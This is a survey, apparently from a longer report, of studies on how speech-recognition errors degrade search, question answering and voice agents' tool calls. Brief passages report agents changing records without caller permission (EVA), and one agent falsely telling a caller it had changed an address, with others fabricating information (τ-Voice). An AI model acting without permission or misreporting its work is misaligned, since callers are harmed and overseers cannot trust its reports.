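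When four people whose first languages were not English read 700 of the questions, the vector search succeeded on 16.6% of them, compared with 38.9% when the synthesizer read the same questions. Training the search model on 40,000 misheard questions raised success to 30.0% on the human voices and 55.4% on the synthetic one. The recognizer, wav2vec 2.0, had a WER of about 21% on the synthetic voice and 40% on the human ones. It often spelled rare words phonetically, while newer recognizers more often write a real but wrong word, so the losses today may be smaller and harder to notice.

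Bao (2026), in *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, tested whether more elaborate search makes up for recognition errors. The test questions need facts from more than one document, such as which of two films had the older director. Bao used synthetic voices with four accents to read them aloud and transcribed the audio with Whisper Large V3. The simplest system searches once by vector similarity. One extension links documents that mention the same people or things and starts its search from the names in the question. Another lets a language model reason about what it has found and write a new search, up to three times. The table shows F1 scores for answers on one of the three question sets, 2WikiMultiHopQA, with the synthetic Nigerian accent, which produced the most errors.

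| System | Correct question | Misheard question | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 0.468 | 0.331 | 0.137 | 29% |
| Repeated search | 0.516 | 0.339 | 0.177 | 34% |
| Linked documents | 0.583 | 0.421 | 0.162 | 28% |
| Both extensions | 0.645 | 0.450 | 0.195 | 30% |

The extensions amplify recognition errors somewhat, as Bao concludes, but much less than Bao's main comparison implies. The full system loses 42% more points than the simple one, but it also starts higher, and both lose about 30% of their original score. On the other two question sets, the full system lost 19% of its score on each, while the simple one lost 17% and 15%. The full system also gave better answers than the simple one to misheard questions on all three sets, so a developer choosing between them would still want the full one.

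Repeated searching can make a recognition error worse. In one question, the Nigerian-accented version turned the film title "Hanuman Patal Vijay" into "Honourable Peter Vijay". The simple system answered with the other film in the question. The system with linked documents still had the word "Vijay" and got half credit. Both systems that searched repeatedly got no credit, and the full one failed because it based its new searches on "Honourable Peter Vijay" and lost the useful clue. Both also lost some credit on the American-accented version, which had only the smaller error "Patil" for "Patal", while the other two systems answered it perfectly.

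At least one name was wrong in 87% to 96% of the cases where a system answered the correct question but failed on the misheard one. By comparison, in 500 real recordings of Nigerian speakers, 51.8% of the utterances with a name had one wrong, a rate that Bao considers comparable to that of the synthetic speech. Wrong names are therefore much more common among the failures than overall, although they were counted with a simple rule that would miss some names and misjudge others.

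Two simple fixes recovered little of the lost score. Searching with up to five transcripts of the same question recovered at most 2.5% and sometimes lowered the score further, because Whisper kept making the same mistake. Replacing each name with the closest-sounding one in the documents recovered 4.4% to 11.1%. Comparing sounds helped much more in Cisco's directory, perhaps because the assistant there had information on where the name was in the sentence and could assume it belonged to an employee.

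### A wrong question about the right passage

Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, removed the search. They gave language models the correct passage as text and the question as a speech transcript, so any loss came from the question. They had a synthetic voice read 1,500 Korean questions and added noise to the audio at seven levels. Whisper Large V3 transcribed the audio, and four language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered.

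Moderate noise lowered scores only slightly. With 7% of the characters wrong, the models kept about 96% of the F1 score they had with the correct questions. At the loudest level, with half the characters wrong, they kept about 67%. The two largest models scored highest at every noise level, but all four lost a similar proportion, which suggests that a better language model can't recover much of the information lost in transcription.

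Some small errors do more harm than the average suggests. Many Korean words are built from single-syllable units of Chinese origin, each written as one character, so one wrong character can produce a different word. In one example, a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty became a question about "the first dynasty". Jung and Choi collected 1,206 cases in which the transcript differed from the question by exactly one character. The smallest model's F1 on these was 0.647, compared with 0.819 on all the questions in their correct form. Part of that gap may exist because questions with unusual words are harder both to transcribe and to answer. Jung and Choi don't report the model's score on the correct versions of these questions.

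Warning models that the question might contain recognition errors and asking them to infer the original intent did not reliably help. It changed the two largest models' scores by less than 0.01 and lowered another's by 0.037. A model that took the spoken question as direct input did better than a cascade built on a similar language model at every noise level, by 0.037 on clean speech and 0.112 on the noisiest.

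### Working from a faulty transcript

The errors can also be in the documents, such as transcripts of meetings or captions of an interview. They matter less in a long recording than in a short question because people repeat important names. If a recognizer gets a name wrong 31% of the time, as in the British transcripts with "Bradford" and "Leicester", a search for the correct spelling will miss a name mentioned once 31% of the time. It will miss a name mentioned three times only 3% of the time, provided the errors are independent. If the recognizer makes the same mistake every time, repetition doesn't help.

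Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, measured how much transcription error such tasks can tolerate. Their method, ENDow, has a synthetic voice read correct transcripts, adds echo and office noise, and transcribes the audio with a small Whisper model. This gave seven versions of each transcript, from perfect to a word error rate of about 0.9. Four language models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini) then summarized meetings, answered questions about court cases and interviews, and labeled single utterances by type, such as question or statement.

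Summaries got significantly worse only once the word error rate (WER) reached a threshold between 0.07 and 0.3, depending on the model. GPT-4o mini judged the summaries, including its own, so the comparison between models is less reliable than the decline measured for each model. The labeling scores barely changed with noise, but the models were poor at this task even with perfect transcripts, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models tolerate noise.

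The researchers next repaired one type of word at a time, using the correct transcript, and measured the benefit for the effort. With g as the relative gain in the task score and d as the drop in WER, the effectiveness at one noise level is

e = g / √d

and the final score averages this over the noise levels. With invented numbers, fixing names might lower WER by 0.04 and raise the task score by 10%, for an effectiveness of 0.5. Fixing all nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs might lower WER by 0.25 and raise the score by 20%, for an effectiveness of 0.4. The larger repair helps more in total, but each corrected name is worth more.

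Repairing entities ranked first for all four models in question answering and for three of the four in summarization. In summarization with Llama 3.1, it ranked fifth of seven, well behind repairing nouns. GPT-4o mini's summaries gained only slightly more per unit of effort from repairing entities (0.499) than from repairing all content words (0.479).

The kind of error mattered even when the WER was the same. Repairing the content words in the worst transcripts lowered their WER from about 0.9 to 0.4. GPT-4o mini summarized the repaired transcripts much better than ordinary transcripts with the same WER, in which many of the wrong words were names, nouns and verbs.

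## What happens when an agent acts on a faulty transcript?

A misheard word in a search can produce a wrong answer, but an agent that acts on the same mistake can cancel a booking or pay the wrong amount. *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (Wang, Su and Xiong, 2026) measured how transcription errors affect an agent's choice of action on simple spoken requests. A small language model chose the right action for 82.3% of the requests when it read correct transcripts, and for 71.9% to 74.9% when it read the output of three speech recognizers. The damage depended strongly on which word was wrong.

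### From audio to tool call

The language model in a cascade receives the transcript and a list of tools, with each tool's name, description and required arguments. If the request fits a tool, the model writes a tool call, a line of structured text containing the tool's name and a value for each argument. Ordinary software then checks the line's format and runs the call.

Suppose a caller tells a clinic's agent, "Move my appointment with Dr. Lowe to the fifteenth." The table shows what could result from each of three one-word errors in the transcript.

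| Transcript | Likely tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move the appointment with Dr. Lowe to the fifteenth | move_appointment(doctor="Lowe", day=15) | Correct despite the error |
| Move my appointment with Dr. Lowe to the fifth | move_appointment(doctor="Lowe", day=5) | Wrong argument value |
| Remove my appointment with Dr. Lowe to the fifteenth | cancel_appointment(doctor="Lowe") | Wrong tool |

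All three transcripts have a WER of 1/9, or 11%. A third kind of failure occurs if the caller says "Don't move my appointment" and the recognizer drops "Don't", because the agent then makes a tool call when it should make none. The software that checks tool calls would accept all of these, since 5 is as valid a day as 15. It would reject only an impossible value, such as day 50.

### One wrong word at a time

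Wang and colleagues named their test SpeechEvalX. It has 594 English requests, half from each of two public tests of spoken tool use. The right response is a single tool call for 540 of them and no call for the other 54. Three recognizers transcribed the audio, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, chose the action. Joint call accuracy is the share of all requests that the model handled correctly:

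joint call accuracy = (correct calls + correct decisions not to call) / all requests

A call counts as correct only if both the tool and the arguments match the reference.

| Transcript from | Joint call accuracy | WER | Correctly made no call | Right tool | Right arguments, if the tool was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 82.3% | – | 88.9% | 91.3% | 89.5% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 74.9% | 6.3% | 85.2% | 86.9% | 85.1% |
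| SenseVoice-Small | 73.2% | 7.2% | 83.3% | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| Paraformer-large | 71.9% | 8.1% | 81.5% | 85.2% | 83.3% |

Accuracy fell by slightly more than one point for each point of word error rate. The language model still caused more failures than the recognizers did. It got 105 of the 594 requests wrong with correct transcripts, and the recognizers' errors added a net 44 to 62 failures.

To measure the effect of a single wrong word, Wang and colleagues altered correct transcripts of 210 of the requests. They made seven versions of each, changing a word with a different role each time. For example, one version of "Set the temperature to 22" replaces "the" with "a", and another replaces "22" with "32". Both changes give the same WER. The original action is still the correct one, because the altered word represents a recognition error, not a new request.

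An edit can turn a right action into a wrong one, and occasionally the reverse. With H for the number of requests harmed and R for the number rescued, the loss is

loss = (H − R) / 210

The table shows the results for Qwen and the losses for a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the same edits.

| Word changed | Harmed | Rescued | Loss in points, Qwen | Loss in points, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
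| Negation | 58 | 4 | 25.7 | 23.3 |
| Number | 51 | 5 | 21.9 | 19.0 |
| Entity | 40 | 4 | 17.1 | 15.7 |
| Intent cue (a word that determines the tool) | 30 | 4 | 12.4 | 10.5 |
| Other argument value | 24 | 4 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| Function word, such as "the" | 8 | 2 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Other word with no role in the task | 5 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

A wrong negation did about nine times as much harm as a wrong function word. It is less certain that wrong negations did more harm than wrong numbers, because their 95% intervals overlap (20.0 to 31.9 points for negations and 16.7 to 27.6 for numbers). The second model's results had the same order and similar sizes. Both models are small, so their agreement is weak evidence about larger ones.

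Only 51 of the 210 edits to numbers turned a right action into a wrong one, which is surprisingly few. When the transcript has 32 and the caller said 22, the model should copy the wrong number and fail every time. The model presumably failed on some of these requests already, but at its usual error rate that would explain only about 40 of the other 159 cases. Perhaps many edits left the intended number recoverable, or the scoring accepted more than one value. Wang and colleagues don't explain it. An error that actually replaces one value with another may therefore do more harm than the measured 21.9 points.

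The 210 requests probably contain more details than a typical command to a phone or speaker, because each had to allow a suitable edit for all seven roles.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether a word's role helps predict which errors will break an action. They trained a simple statistical model on the edits and scored it by how often it ranked a harmful edit above a harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. Using only the size and type of the edit and a few similar facts, the model scored 0.62. Adding semantic distance raised this to 0.68, and adding a WER variant that gives more weight to important words raised it to 0.70. Including whether the edit touched an important word gave 0.73, and including the word's exact role gave 0.78. The role adds information that the measures of meaning miss, though a score of 0.78 still leaves many failures unpredicted. The method needs the correct transcript,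 so developers can use it in testing but not during a live call.

### How the calls failed

The seven kinds of edit harmed 216 actions in total. Wang and colleagues sorted these actions by what was wrong with the final output, counting each one once.

| Failure | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong argument value | 103 | 47.7% |
| Missing or invalid argument | 48 | 22.2% |
| Wrong tool | 42 | 19.4% |
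| Wrong decision on whether to make a call | 17 | 7.9% |
| Output that software can't read | 6 | 2.8% |

Software can reject unreadable output and, often, tool calls with a missing argument. But two thirds of the failures are wrong values or wrong tools, and those tool calls can be well formed. Detecting these errors requires a source outside the tool call, such as the caller or an existing record.

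The test provides less evidence about calls that an agent should not have made. The 17 wrong decisions may include both missed and unwanted calls. Only 54 requests in the whole set required no action, and recognition errors reduced the number that the model handled correctly from 48 to between 44 and 46.

### Errors that recognizers really made

Wang and colleagues studied the three recognizers' own errors by pooling their transcripts, labeling the errors by role and counting how often the action failed.

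| Error in the transcript | Transcripts with it | Action failed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 42 | 20 | 48% |
| Number | 104 | 35 | 34% |
| Entity | 128 | 37 | 29% |
| Intent cue | 87 | 23 | 26% |
| Other argument value | 159 | 29 | 18% |
| Function word | 201 | 19 | 9% |
| Other word with no role | 236 | 17 | 7% |

These shares don't measure the harm that each error causes, because one transcript can contain several errors and its failure counts against every role involved. The 180 failures in the table may therefore come from fewer than 180 transcripts. A wrong "the" may be in the same transcript as a wrong date, which would explain why function words look three times as harmful here as in the planted edits. Some actions would probably have failed even with a correct transcript. Requests that are hard to transcribe may also be hard to carry out, because they are longer or more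 detailed.

The most harmful errors are the rarest in these counts. Multiplying each count by Qwen's loss from the planted edits gives a rough estimate of the failures each role caused: 23 for numbers, 22 for entities, 15 for other argument values, and 11 each for negations and intent cues. On that estimate, a developer would prevent more failures by improving recognition of numbers and entities than of negations, even though a lost "not" does more harm when it happens. The estimate assumes that a real error does as much harm as a planted one, which nobody has tested.

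SpeechEvalX uses synthetic speech, which is often easier to recognize than real voices, so transcripts of real callers might contain more errors. A larger language model might use context to recover from more of these errors, or make fewer mistakes of its own. The benchmark's requests are all in English and need at most one tool call. In a longer conversation, the caller could correct a mistake, but the mistake could also affect later steps.

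### Choosing a recognizer by its word error rate

Choosing the recognizer with the lowest WER can be a poor way to reduce failed actions. In Baumgartner and colleagues' test of dictated workplace messages, the setup with the lowest WER, AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro, preserved every important value in only 50.3% of recordings. OpenAI's gpt-live-transcribe did so in 68.7%, with a slightly higher WER of 5.9%. Across all the setups, the rank correlation between WER and this success rate was only −0.22.

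Success also fell as recordings contained more values. The setups succeeded on 63.5% of recordings with three values and 41.4% of those with seven or eight, although they preserved individual values about equally often in both groups (84% and 85%).

Values that depend on symbols and exact boundaries were the hardest to preserve. The median setup preserved 47% of web addresses, 52% of typed commands, 55% of file paths and 55% of postal addresses. In one of the paper's examples, "--dry-run" becomes "dry run". Programmers add this option to see what a command would do without actually doing it. An agent reading that transcript could leave the option out and run the command for real.

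Vals AI, which publishes rankings of AI models, ran Baumgartner and colleagues' test on 17 recognizers in August 2026. The ranking page includes a message about a returned product, as transcribed by OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe. The transcript reads fluently, but only one of the message's four important values was transcribed correctly. The serial number SN-K8R-2001 became SN-KHR-2001, and "lakeroute" became "lakeroot" in the web address for the inspection photos. GPT-4o Transcribe had the highest word accuracy of the 17 recognizers, at 96.0%, but succeeded on 59.7% of recordings.

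No agent acted on any of these transcripts. A good agent might find the right product in a customer's order history despite a wrong serial number, while a poor one might mishandle a value that the recognizer got right. The success rates measure the information available to an agent, so they aren't an exact prediction of how often it will act correctly.

### Whole phone calls

EVA, a test framework from the software company ServiceNow, lets voice agents act during a call. A program plays a caller with a specific request, such as a later flight, and speaks to the agent aloud. The agent uses tools that read and change a database. The test then compares the final database with the one a correct call would leave. According to Hugging Face's *A New Framework for Evaluating Voice Agents (EVA)* (2026), which covers 20 systems and 50 simulated airline calls, misheard names and codes were a dominant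 cause of failure. One wrong character in a confirmation code can stop the agent from verifying the caller, and the whole call then fails.

The announcement gives no figures for this, but the fuller study, *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), does. It extended the test to 213 scenarios by adding calls to a healthcare employer's personnel department and a company's IT support desk, and ran each scenario five times. Seven of the 12 systems were cascades. A language model graded how often each recognizer got important names, dates and codes right. ElevenLabs' Scribe scored close to 100%, and the others scored between 59% and 78%.

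| Recognizer and language model | Call finished properly | Caller verified | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe, Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 89% | 73.6% |
| Parakeet, Gemma 4 31B | 97% | 87% | 63.7% |
| Nova-3, GPT-5.4 | 66% | 85% | 60.9% |
| Nova-3, GPT-5.4 mini | 90% | 83% | 46.5% |
| Whisper Large V3, Qwen3.5 27B | 75% | 60% | 41.7% |
| Ink-Whisper, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 65% | 37.4% |
| Cohere Transcribe, Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 68% | 33.8% |

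Cascades whose recognizers got more names and codes right also completed more tasks, with a correlation of 0.93. Those that got less than 70% of names and codes right completed 37% of tasks on average, compared with 60% for the rest. However, the correlation is based on only seven systems, which also differ in their language models. The two that used Nova-3 had similar transcripts, but their task completion rates differed by 14 points. The system with nearly perfect transcripts still failed a quarter of its tasks, so better recognition alone would not prevent all of these agents' failures.

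Many calls failed because the agent stopped responding. In five of the seven cascades, more than half of these silences came after the caller said fewer than five words, often a confirmation such as "Yes, that's correct". Bogavelli and colleagues don't trace the cause, but recognizers often miss one-word replies, as the German interviews showed, and software that detects speech can discard them. An agent waiting for permission does nothing if it never receives the "yes".

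A French accent lowered the cascades' task completion by 10 points on average, and so did coffee shop noise. Together they lowered it by 19 points, compared with less than 5 for models that process the sound directly. The simulated callers corrected an agent that misheard them and spelled codes with the phonetic alphabet ("C as in Charlie"), which many real callers wouldn't do.

A misheard confirmation code usually does limited damage. In the airline calls, the agent needs both a code and a last name to find a booking. A wrong code rarely belongs to a passenger with the same last name, so the lookup usually fails and the agent can ask again. But the software has no existing record to check a new phone number or an amount of money against, so it doesn't stop a wrong one.

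### Dictated instructions

People also speak to agents outside phone calls, for example to dictate instructions to a coding assistant. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) compared how speech and typing affect the accuracy of five open language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The six standard tests included school arithmetic, programming and multiple-choice questions.

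This study simulated dictation without recording any speech. A language model rewrote written questions to look like dictation, and simple programs added typing errors to separate copies. The simulated dictation lowered accuracy by an average of 9.7% relative to the original questions, and the typing errors lowered it by 3.0%. The largest loss, 24.1%, came from imitating a dictation app that condenses what the user said. Without that version, the average loss from simulated dictation is 6.8%, still more than twice the loss from typing errors.

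Condensing lowered accuracy partly because it changed the meaning of some questions. When Hu and colleagues kept only questions that a language model judged to have the same meaning, the loss shrank from 24.1% to 14.9%. Versions that kept fewer of the original question's tokens lost more accuracy. Adding "um" and "like" to written questions lowered accuracy by 4.4%, but deleting such words from spoken versions did not recover any accuracy, so the wording and sentence structure of speech apparently caused the loss.

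The gap between speech and typing was 6 to 7 points in arithmetic and programming, where the model has to work out an answer, and about zero in multiple choice. The gap also depends on how many typing errors the researchers assumed. Accuracy barely changed until about 12% of the words had a typing error, and fell by 30 to 40 points on one arithmetic test when every word had one.

These results concern phrasing much more than misheard words. Replacing words with others that sound the same lowered performance by only 0.4%, but Hu and colleagues changed at most three words per question and left number words alone. Wang and colleagues' edits suggest that numbers are among the words that matter most. Hu and colleagues also used single questions without any tools, so their study tests less about agents than its title suggests. The results still point to a risk for agents, because an app that tidies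 dictation can change an instruction even when the recognizer got every word right.

### When later steps repair the errors

A cascade can recover from many recognition errors when the task is well defined. *Voice-Interactive Surgical Agent for Multimodal Patient Data Control* (Park, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent for surgeons who operate with a robot and can't free their hands or eyes. It responds to spoken commands by displaying patient data, CT scans or a 3D model of the patient's anatomy over the surgical video.

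Whisper Medium transcribes the command. Gemma 3, a language model with 27 billion parameters, then corrects the transcript and decides whether it is a valid command. If it isn't, the agent listens again. Otherwise, Gemma 3 chooses one of three specialized agents, which picks the action and its settings.

Park and colleagues tested 240 commands and counted successes in three ways. When every step had to be right, including the transcript, 65.8% of the commands succeeded. The rate rose to 89.2% when later steps could repair an earlier mistake, and to 95.8% when the user could also repeat a rejected command up to three times. The later steps saved about 56 commands and repetition about 16, leaving ten failures.

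Most of the errors replaced a medical word with a common one. "CT" became "city", "coronal" (a direction for viewing a scan) became "corona", and "zoom" became "June". The correction step could repair these because few commands make sense in this system, and a request to display a city would not. The language model's instructions also list "city" for "CT" as a known error and include the last three commands as context. Sometimes a partial repair was enough. The recognizer turned "age info" into "Age in full", the correction step changed that to "Age information in full", and the agent then displayed the patient's age.

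These rules suit this system but would not transfer to a hotel or a bank, where a caller might mention a city. Park and colleagues refined the instructions by studying failures, so the agent might do worse on new commands. The agent was weaker at recognizing requests it couldn't fulfill. It accepted 3 of 15, including a question about the patient's vital signs, and then showed the wrong information or hid what was on the screen.

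A mistake here changes only the display and leaves the patient's data intact. The surgeon sees at once that the wrong scan has appeared and can repeat the command. The 95.8% figure depends on this, because repeating a command helps only if someone notices the mistake in time.

### Errors that stay in a record

When an agent gives a wrong answer, it usually goes to the person who asked, who may doubt it and ask again. An error is harder to catch when the agent saves it to a database, because it reaches people and programs without access to the conversation. A misheard phone number looks the same in the record as one that a clerk typed correctly, and the recognizer's confidence score is lost unless someone stored it. If the new value replaced an old one, the correct number may be lost too.

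Suppose an agent stores a customer's email address with one wrong letter, and the next invoice goes to a stranger. When the customer calls to complain and gives the right address, the agent checks it against the faulty record and refuses to verify the caller, so the same recognition error causes a second failure. EVA compares databases at the end of a single call, so it doesn't measure what happens afterward.

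An agent could catch some of these errors by reading each change back to the caller before making it. The agents in EVA's airline calls have instructions to explain each change and get explicit permission first. Bogavelli and colleagues found that agents broke at least one rule in 61% of conversations across all 12 systems, and changing data without permission was a common violation. When an agent skips this step, the caller loses the best chance to notice a wrong value.

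*τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) measures how often wrong values end up in a record. In each of 200 tasks, an agent calls a simulated person, asks for a missing value such as a name or an address, and writes it to a database. The agent passes only if the value matches exactly. An agent communicating by text passed all 200 tasks. Four voice setups got the value right under all three conditions (normal, noisy, and with interruptions) in 14% to 41% of tasks.

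The voice systems processed sound directly, so these are not transcript errors, but a wrong value in a record does the same damage either way. Dates were right under all three conditions 60% of the time and phone numbers 47%, compared with 8% for email addresses and 2% for medication names. Dates and phone numbers have fixed formats, which narrow the possibilities. When the agents checked a value they had first misheard, they ended up with the correct one only 24% to 37% of the time.

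Most real records have several fields, and one wrong field spoils the whole record. In calls with three values, the agents got about 75% of the individual values right but all three right in only 53% of calls. In a related test, the software checked each value before the agent moved on and let it try again after an error, and the share of calls with every value right rose from 64% to 82%. A real system can make this check only if it has something to compare the value with, and for a customer's new address it often doesn't.

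## Do models that hear the audio directly avoid these errors?

Audio-native models still mishear names and numbers. In simulated customer service calls, one such model got a name, number or code wrong in 32% of calls, compared with 2% when it did the same tasks by text. When both use the same language model, cascades and audio-native systems score about equally in tests. Audio-native models do better in some conditions, such as when a speaker changes their mind mid-sentence, but their mishearings are harder to trace.

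### Why skipping the transcript could help

In a cascade, the recognizer chooses one transcript before the language model receives anything. In the example of the nurse on the poor phone line, it chose "Lamisil" at odds of about seven to one. If the patient's record mentions epilepsy, and this makes an order for Lamictal fifty times as likely as one for Lamisil, the combined odds are 50 to 7 in favor of Lamictal, the correct drug. A model with both the audio and the record could in principle work this out, but a cascade could do so only if the recognizer also passed on its n-best list and "Lamictal" was on it.

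Sound also keeps the tone and emphasis that a transcript loses. A rising voice, for example, can turn "the fifteenth" into a question.

The main drawback of these models is that developers have no transcript to inspect when something goes wrong. Voice models have also tended to reason less well than text models, partly because callers won't wait while a model reasons. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced GPT-Realtime-2 in May 2026 as the company's first voice model with GPT-5-class reasoning. GPT-5 is a text model from August 2025.

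### A transcript inside the model

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, asks when access to the sound should matter at all. With A for the audio, T for the transcript and Y for the right answer, the "acoustic surplus" of a task is

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The recognizer makes the transcript from the sound, so the transcript can't contain more information about the answer than the sound does, and the surplus is never negative. When it is close to zero, as it should be for factual questions in clear speech, the two designs ought to give the same answers and make the same mistakes.

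Billa tested this by comparing each of three open speech models with a cascade that pairs Whisper Large V3 with the same language model the speech model contains. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its matching cascade. When both got the topic of a news story wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Most of these shared mistakes were reasoning errors, but some came from mishearing. In a question about a "mountie" at a subway, both systems heard the word as "Amante", lost the clue to Canada and answered New York instead of Toronto. Ultravox uses Whisper's encoder, which may explain why it mishears the same words.

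Billa also examined how the speech models get from the audio to an answer. The words of the transcript appeared in the models' internal layers, and the models needed this internal text to do the tasks. An audio-native model can therefore get a word wrong much as a recognizer does, but the error is hidden inside the model. Qwen2-Audio agreed with its cascade much less than the other models did with theirs, though it was no more accurate.

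Hearing the audio helped little, even on tasks where tone of voice should matter. When naming the emotion in lines from the television series *Friends*, the strongest cascade was right 51.8% of the time, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 51.9%, and the three open speech models between 30% and 44%. Gemini was better than the cascade at detecting sarcasm, 68% to 60%. Newer models may use tone better.

### The same request, written and spoken

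Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) at Dialpad, a business phone company, measured how much worse models perform on spoken requests than on written ones in *From Text to Voice*. They gave models each request in both forms, using two public text tests of tool use. Confetti, with 313 requests, tests whether a model makes the right tool call, and When2Call, with 300, tests whether it correctly decides when to make one. Three speech synthesizers, each with a male and a female voice, read the requests aloud, so every recording has a written version with the same correct answer.

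All seven models were audio-native. Their average scores on spoken Confetti ranged from 23.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Live to 70.4% for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. That gap is far larger than any difference in the next table, which covers the three models that Laskar and colleagues also tested on the written requests and in a cascade with GPT-4o Transcribe as the recognizer.

| Model | Written request | Spoken, sound direct to model | Spoken, through a transcript |
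|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 73.0 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 62.2 | 60.4 | 58.9 |

Speech lowered the models' scores by 1.8 to 4.8 points when they received the audio directly and by 1.7 to 5.2 points when they received a transcript. The two designs never differ by more than 1.5 points, or about five requests out of 313, and neither is consistently better. *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026) also found the two about equal for Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, while an older OpenAI audio model did worse than the transcript approach.

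Laskar and colleagues then collected the cases in which a model made the right call from the written request but a wrong one from the recording.

| Model | Cases | Wrong value | Wrong decision on using tools | Wrong tool | Missing or invalid argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 229 | 57.2% | 25.8% | 11.8% | 5.2% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 254 | 54.3% | 37.4% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 329 | 39.5% | 30.4% | 15.5% | 14.6% |

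Wrong values are the largest group of errors for every model, as they were when Wang and colleagues planted errors in transcripts. The group includes values that a model left incomplete, so not all of these cases are mishearings.

Across six voices, Gemini failed on 12% of the 1,878 spoken attempts after getting the written version right, a surprisingly high share given that its average score fell by only 2.6 points. Gains on other requests must have offset many of the losses. Some of these changes would probably appear if the models took the written test twice, since their answers vary from run to run. The average score also gives partial credit, while the case count doesn't. A small average gap therefore doesn't mean that a model handles nearly every spoken request as it would the written one.

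### Calls that stop at the caller's name

Customer service calls often depend on a spelled surname or an order number, which single requests rarely do. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests whole calls, using 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from an existing text benchmark. A program plays the caller with a synthetic voice, and the agent passes if it leaves the database in the right state and tells the caller what the task requires. In the clean condition, callers have American accents and a quiet line. The realistic condition adds varied accents, street noise, gaps in the audio and interruptions.

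All three voice systems in the study are audio-native. It has no cascade for comparison, only text agents.

| Agent | Text | Clean calls | Realistic calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasons before answering) | 85% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 (does not) | 54% | – | – |
| xAI's Grok Voice Agent | – | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 | – | 49% | 35% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Live | – | 31% | 26% |

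The text and voice agents in *τ-Voice* are different models, so comparing them can't support the lay summary's claim that the gap between them is largely due to voice itself. In text, GPT-5 beats GPT-4.1 by 31 points, and on telecom tasks the Grok voice agent scored higher in clean calls (58%) than GPT-4.1 did in text (34%).

Two people examined 91 failed calls on tasks that most systems could do under easier conditions, and labeled the first serious error in each. In 26 calls (29%), the agent misheard the caller. In 29 others it heard well enough but reasoned or acted wrongly, and in 12 it made something up. The rest were mostly silences, timeouts and mistakes by the simulated caller. Mishearing was more common in calls that failed only under realistic conditions (16 of 48) than in those that failed even on a clean line (10 of 43).

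The most common obstacle was checking who was calling. A retail agent has to find the customer's account by email address, or by name and zip code, before it can do anything else. Its instructions are to ask callers to spell these out letter by letter, and to ask again if the lookup fails. Agents still got spelled names and email addresses wrong, which made every later step of the call impossible. Misheard confirmation codes blocked the cascades in EVA in the same way.

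An agent that hears a name correctly can still fail the task. In one call, a customer named Mei Patel spelled her name over street noise, and Google's agent found her account. It had already tried to look up an email address she never gave, "pat.doe@example.com". It later told her it had changed the address on an order when it hadn't, and it made only one of the four changes she needed.

### Training an agent to cope with mishearing

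The 32% figure comes from *SpeechGym* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a practice environment for voice agents built from the same set of tasks, plus some in banking. One copy of Qwen3-Omni plays the caller and another plays the agent, and they speak to each other in audio. The same tasks also run as text, so the researchers could compare failures in speech and in text.

| Failure | Share of spoken calls | Share of text conversations |
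|---|---|---|
| Misheard a name, number or code | 32% | 2% |
| Tool error | 42% | 26% |
| Kept repeating a failed tool call | 29% | 18% |

The agent can pick the right tool but enter a wrong digit, then retry the same digits after the lookup fails until it runs out of steps. Mishearing probably explains only part of the tool errors, because the agent also made them in 26% of text conversations, where there was almost nothing to mishear.

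Yet Qwen3-Omni lost only 1.8 points on Laskar and colleagues' spoken requests. The two results are compatible if a whole call gives the model many more chances to make an error. With five values in a call, an error rate of about 7% per value would cause errors in 32% of calls.

Fan and colleagues trained the agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and the training strengthens whatever earned a higher reward. The agent attempted each task four times, and each attempt counted in proportion to how far it stood from the group's average:

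advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the only reward comes at the end and all four attempts fail, every reward is zero and the agent learns nothing. This happened in 84% of the groups. The researchers added a small reward during the call, +0.1 for each tool call that worked and −0.1 for each that failed. In their example, four failed attempts might now total 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.15, so the advantages are roughly 1.2, −1.5, 0.5 and −0.2, and the agent learns to act more like the first attempt and less like the second. In the actual training, each turn has its own total of the rewards that follow it. With this change, the agent could learn from 99.6% of groups.

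A database lookup with a misheard order number usually fails, so this reward discourages such errors without anyone having to label them. It works less well for values that the database can't check. If the caller gives a new address and the agent stores it with the wrong house number, the tool call succeeds and earns +0.1, and only the check at the end of the call penalizes the error.

The researchers then ran the agent on τ-Voice, whose simulated caller, voices and phone line differ from those in training.

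| Measure on τ-Voice | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 24% | 53% |
| Made a change it shouldn't have | 23% | 10% |
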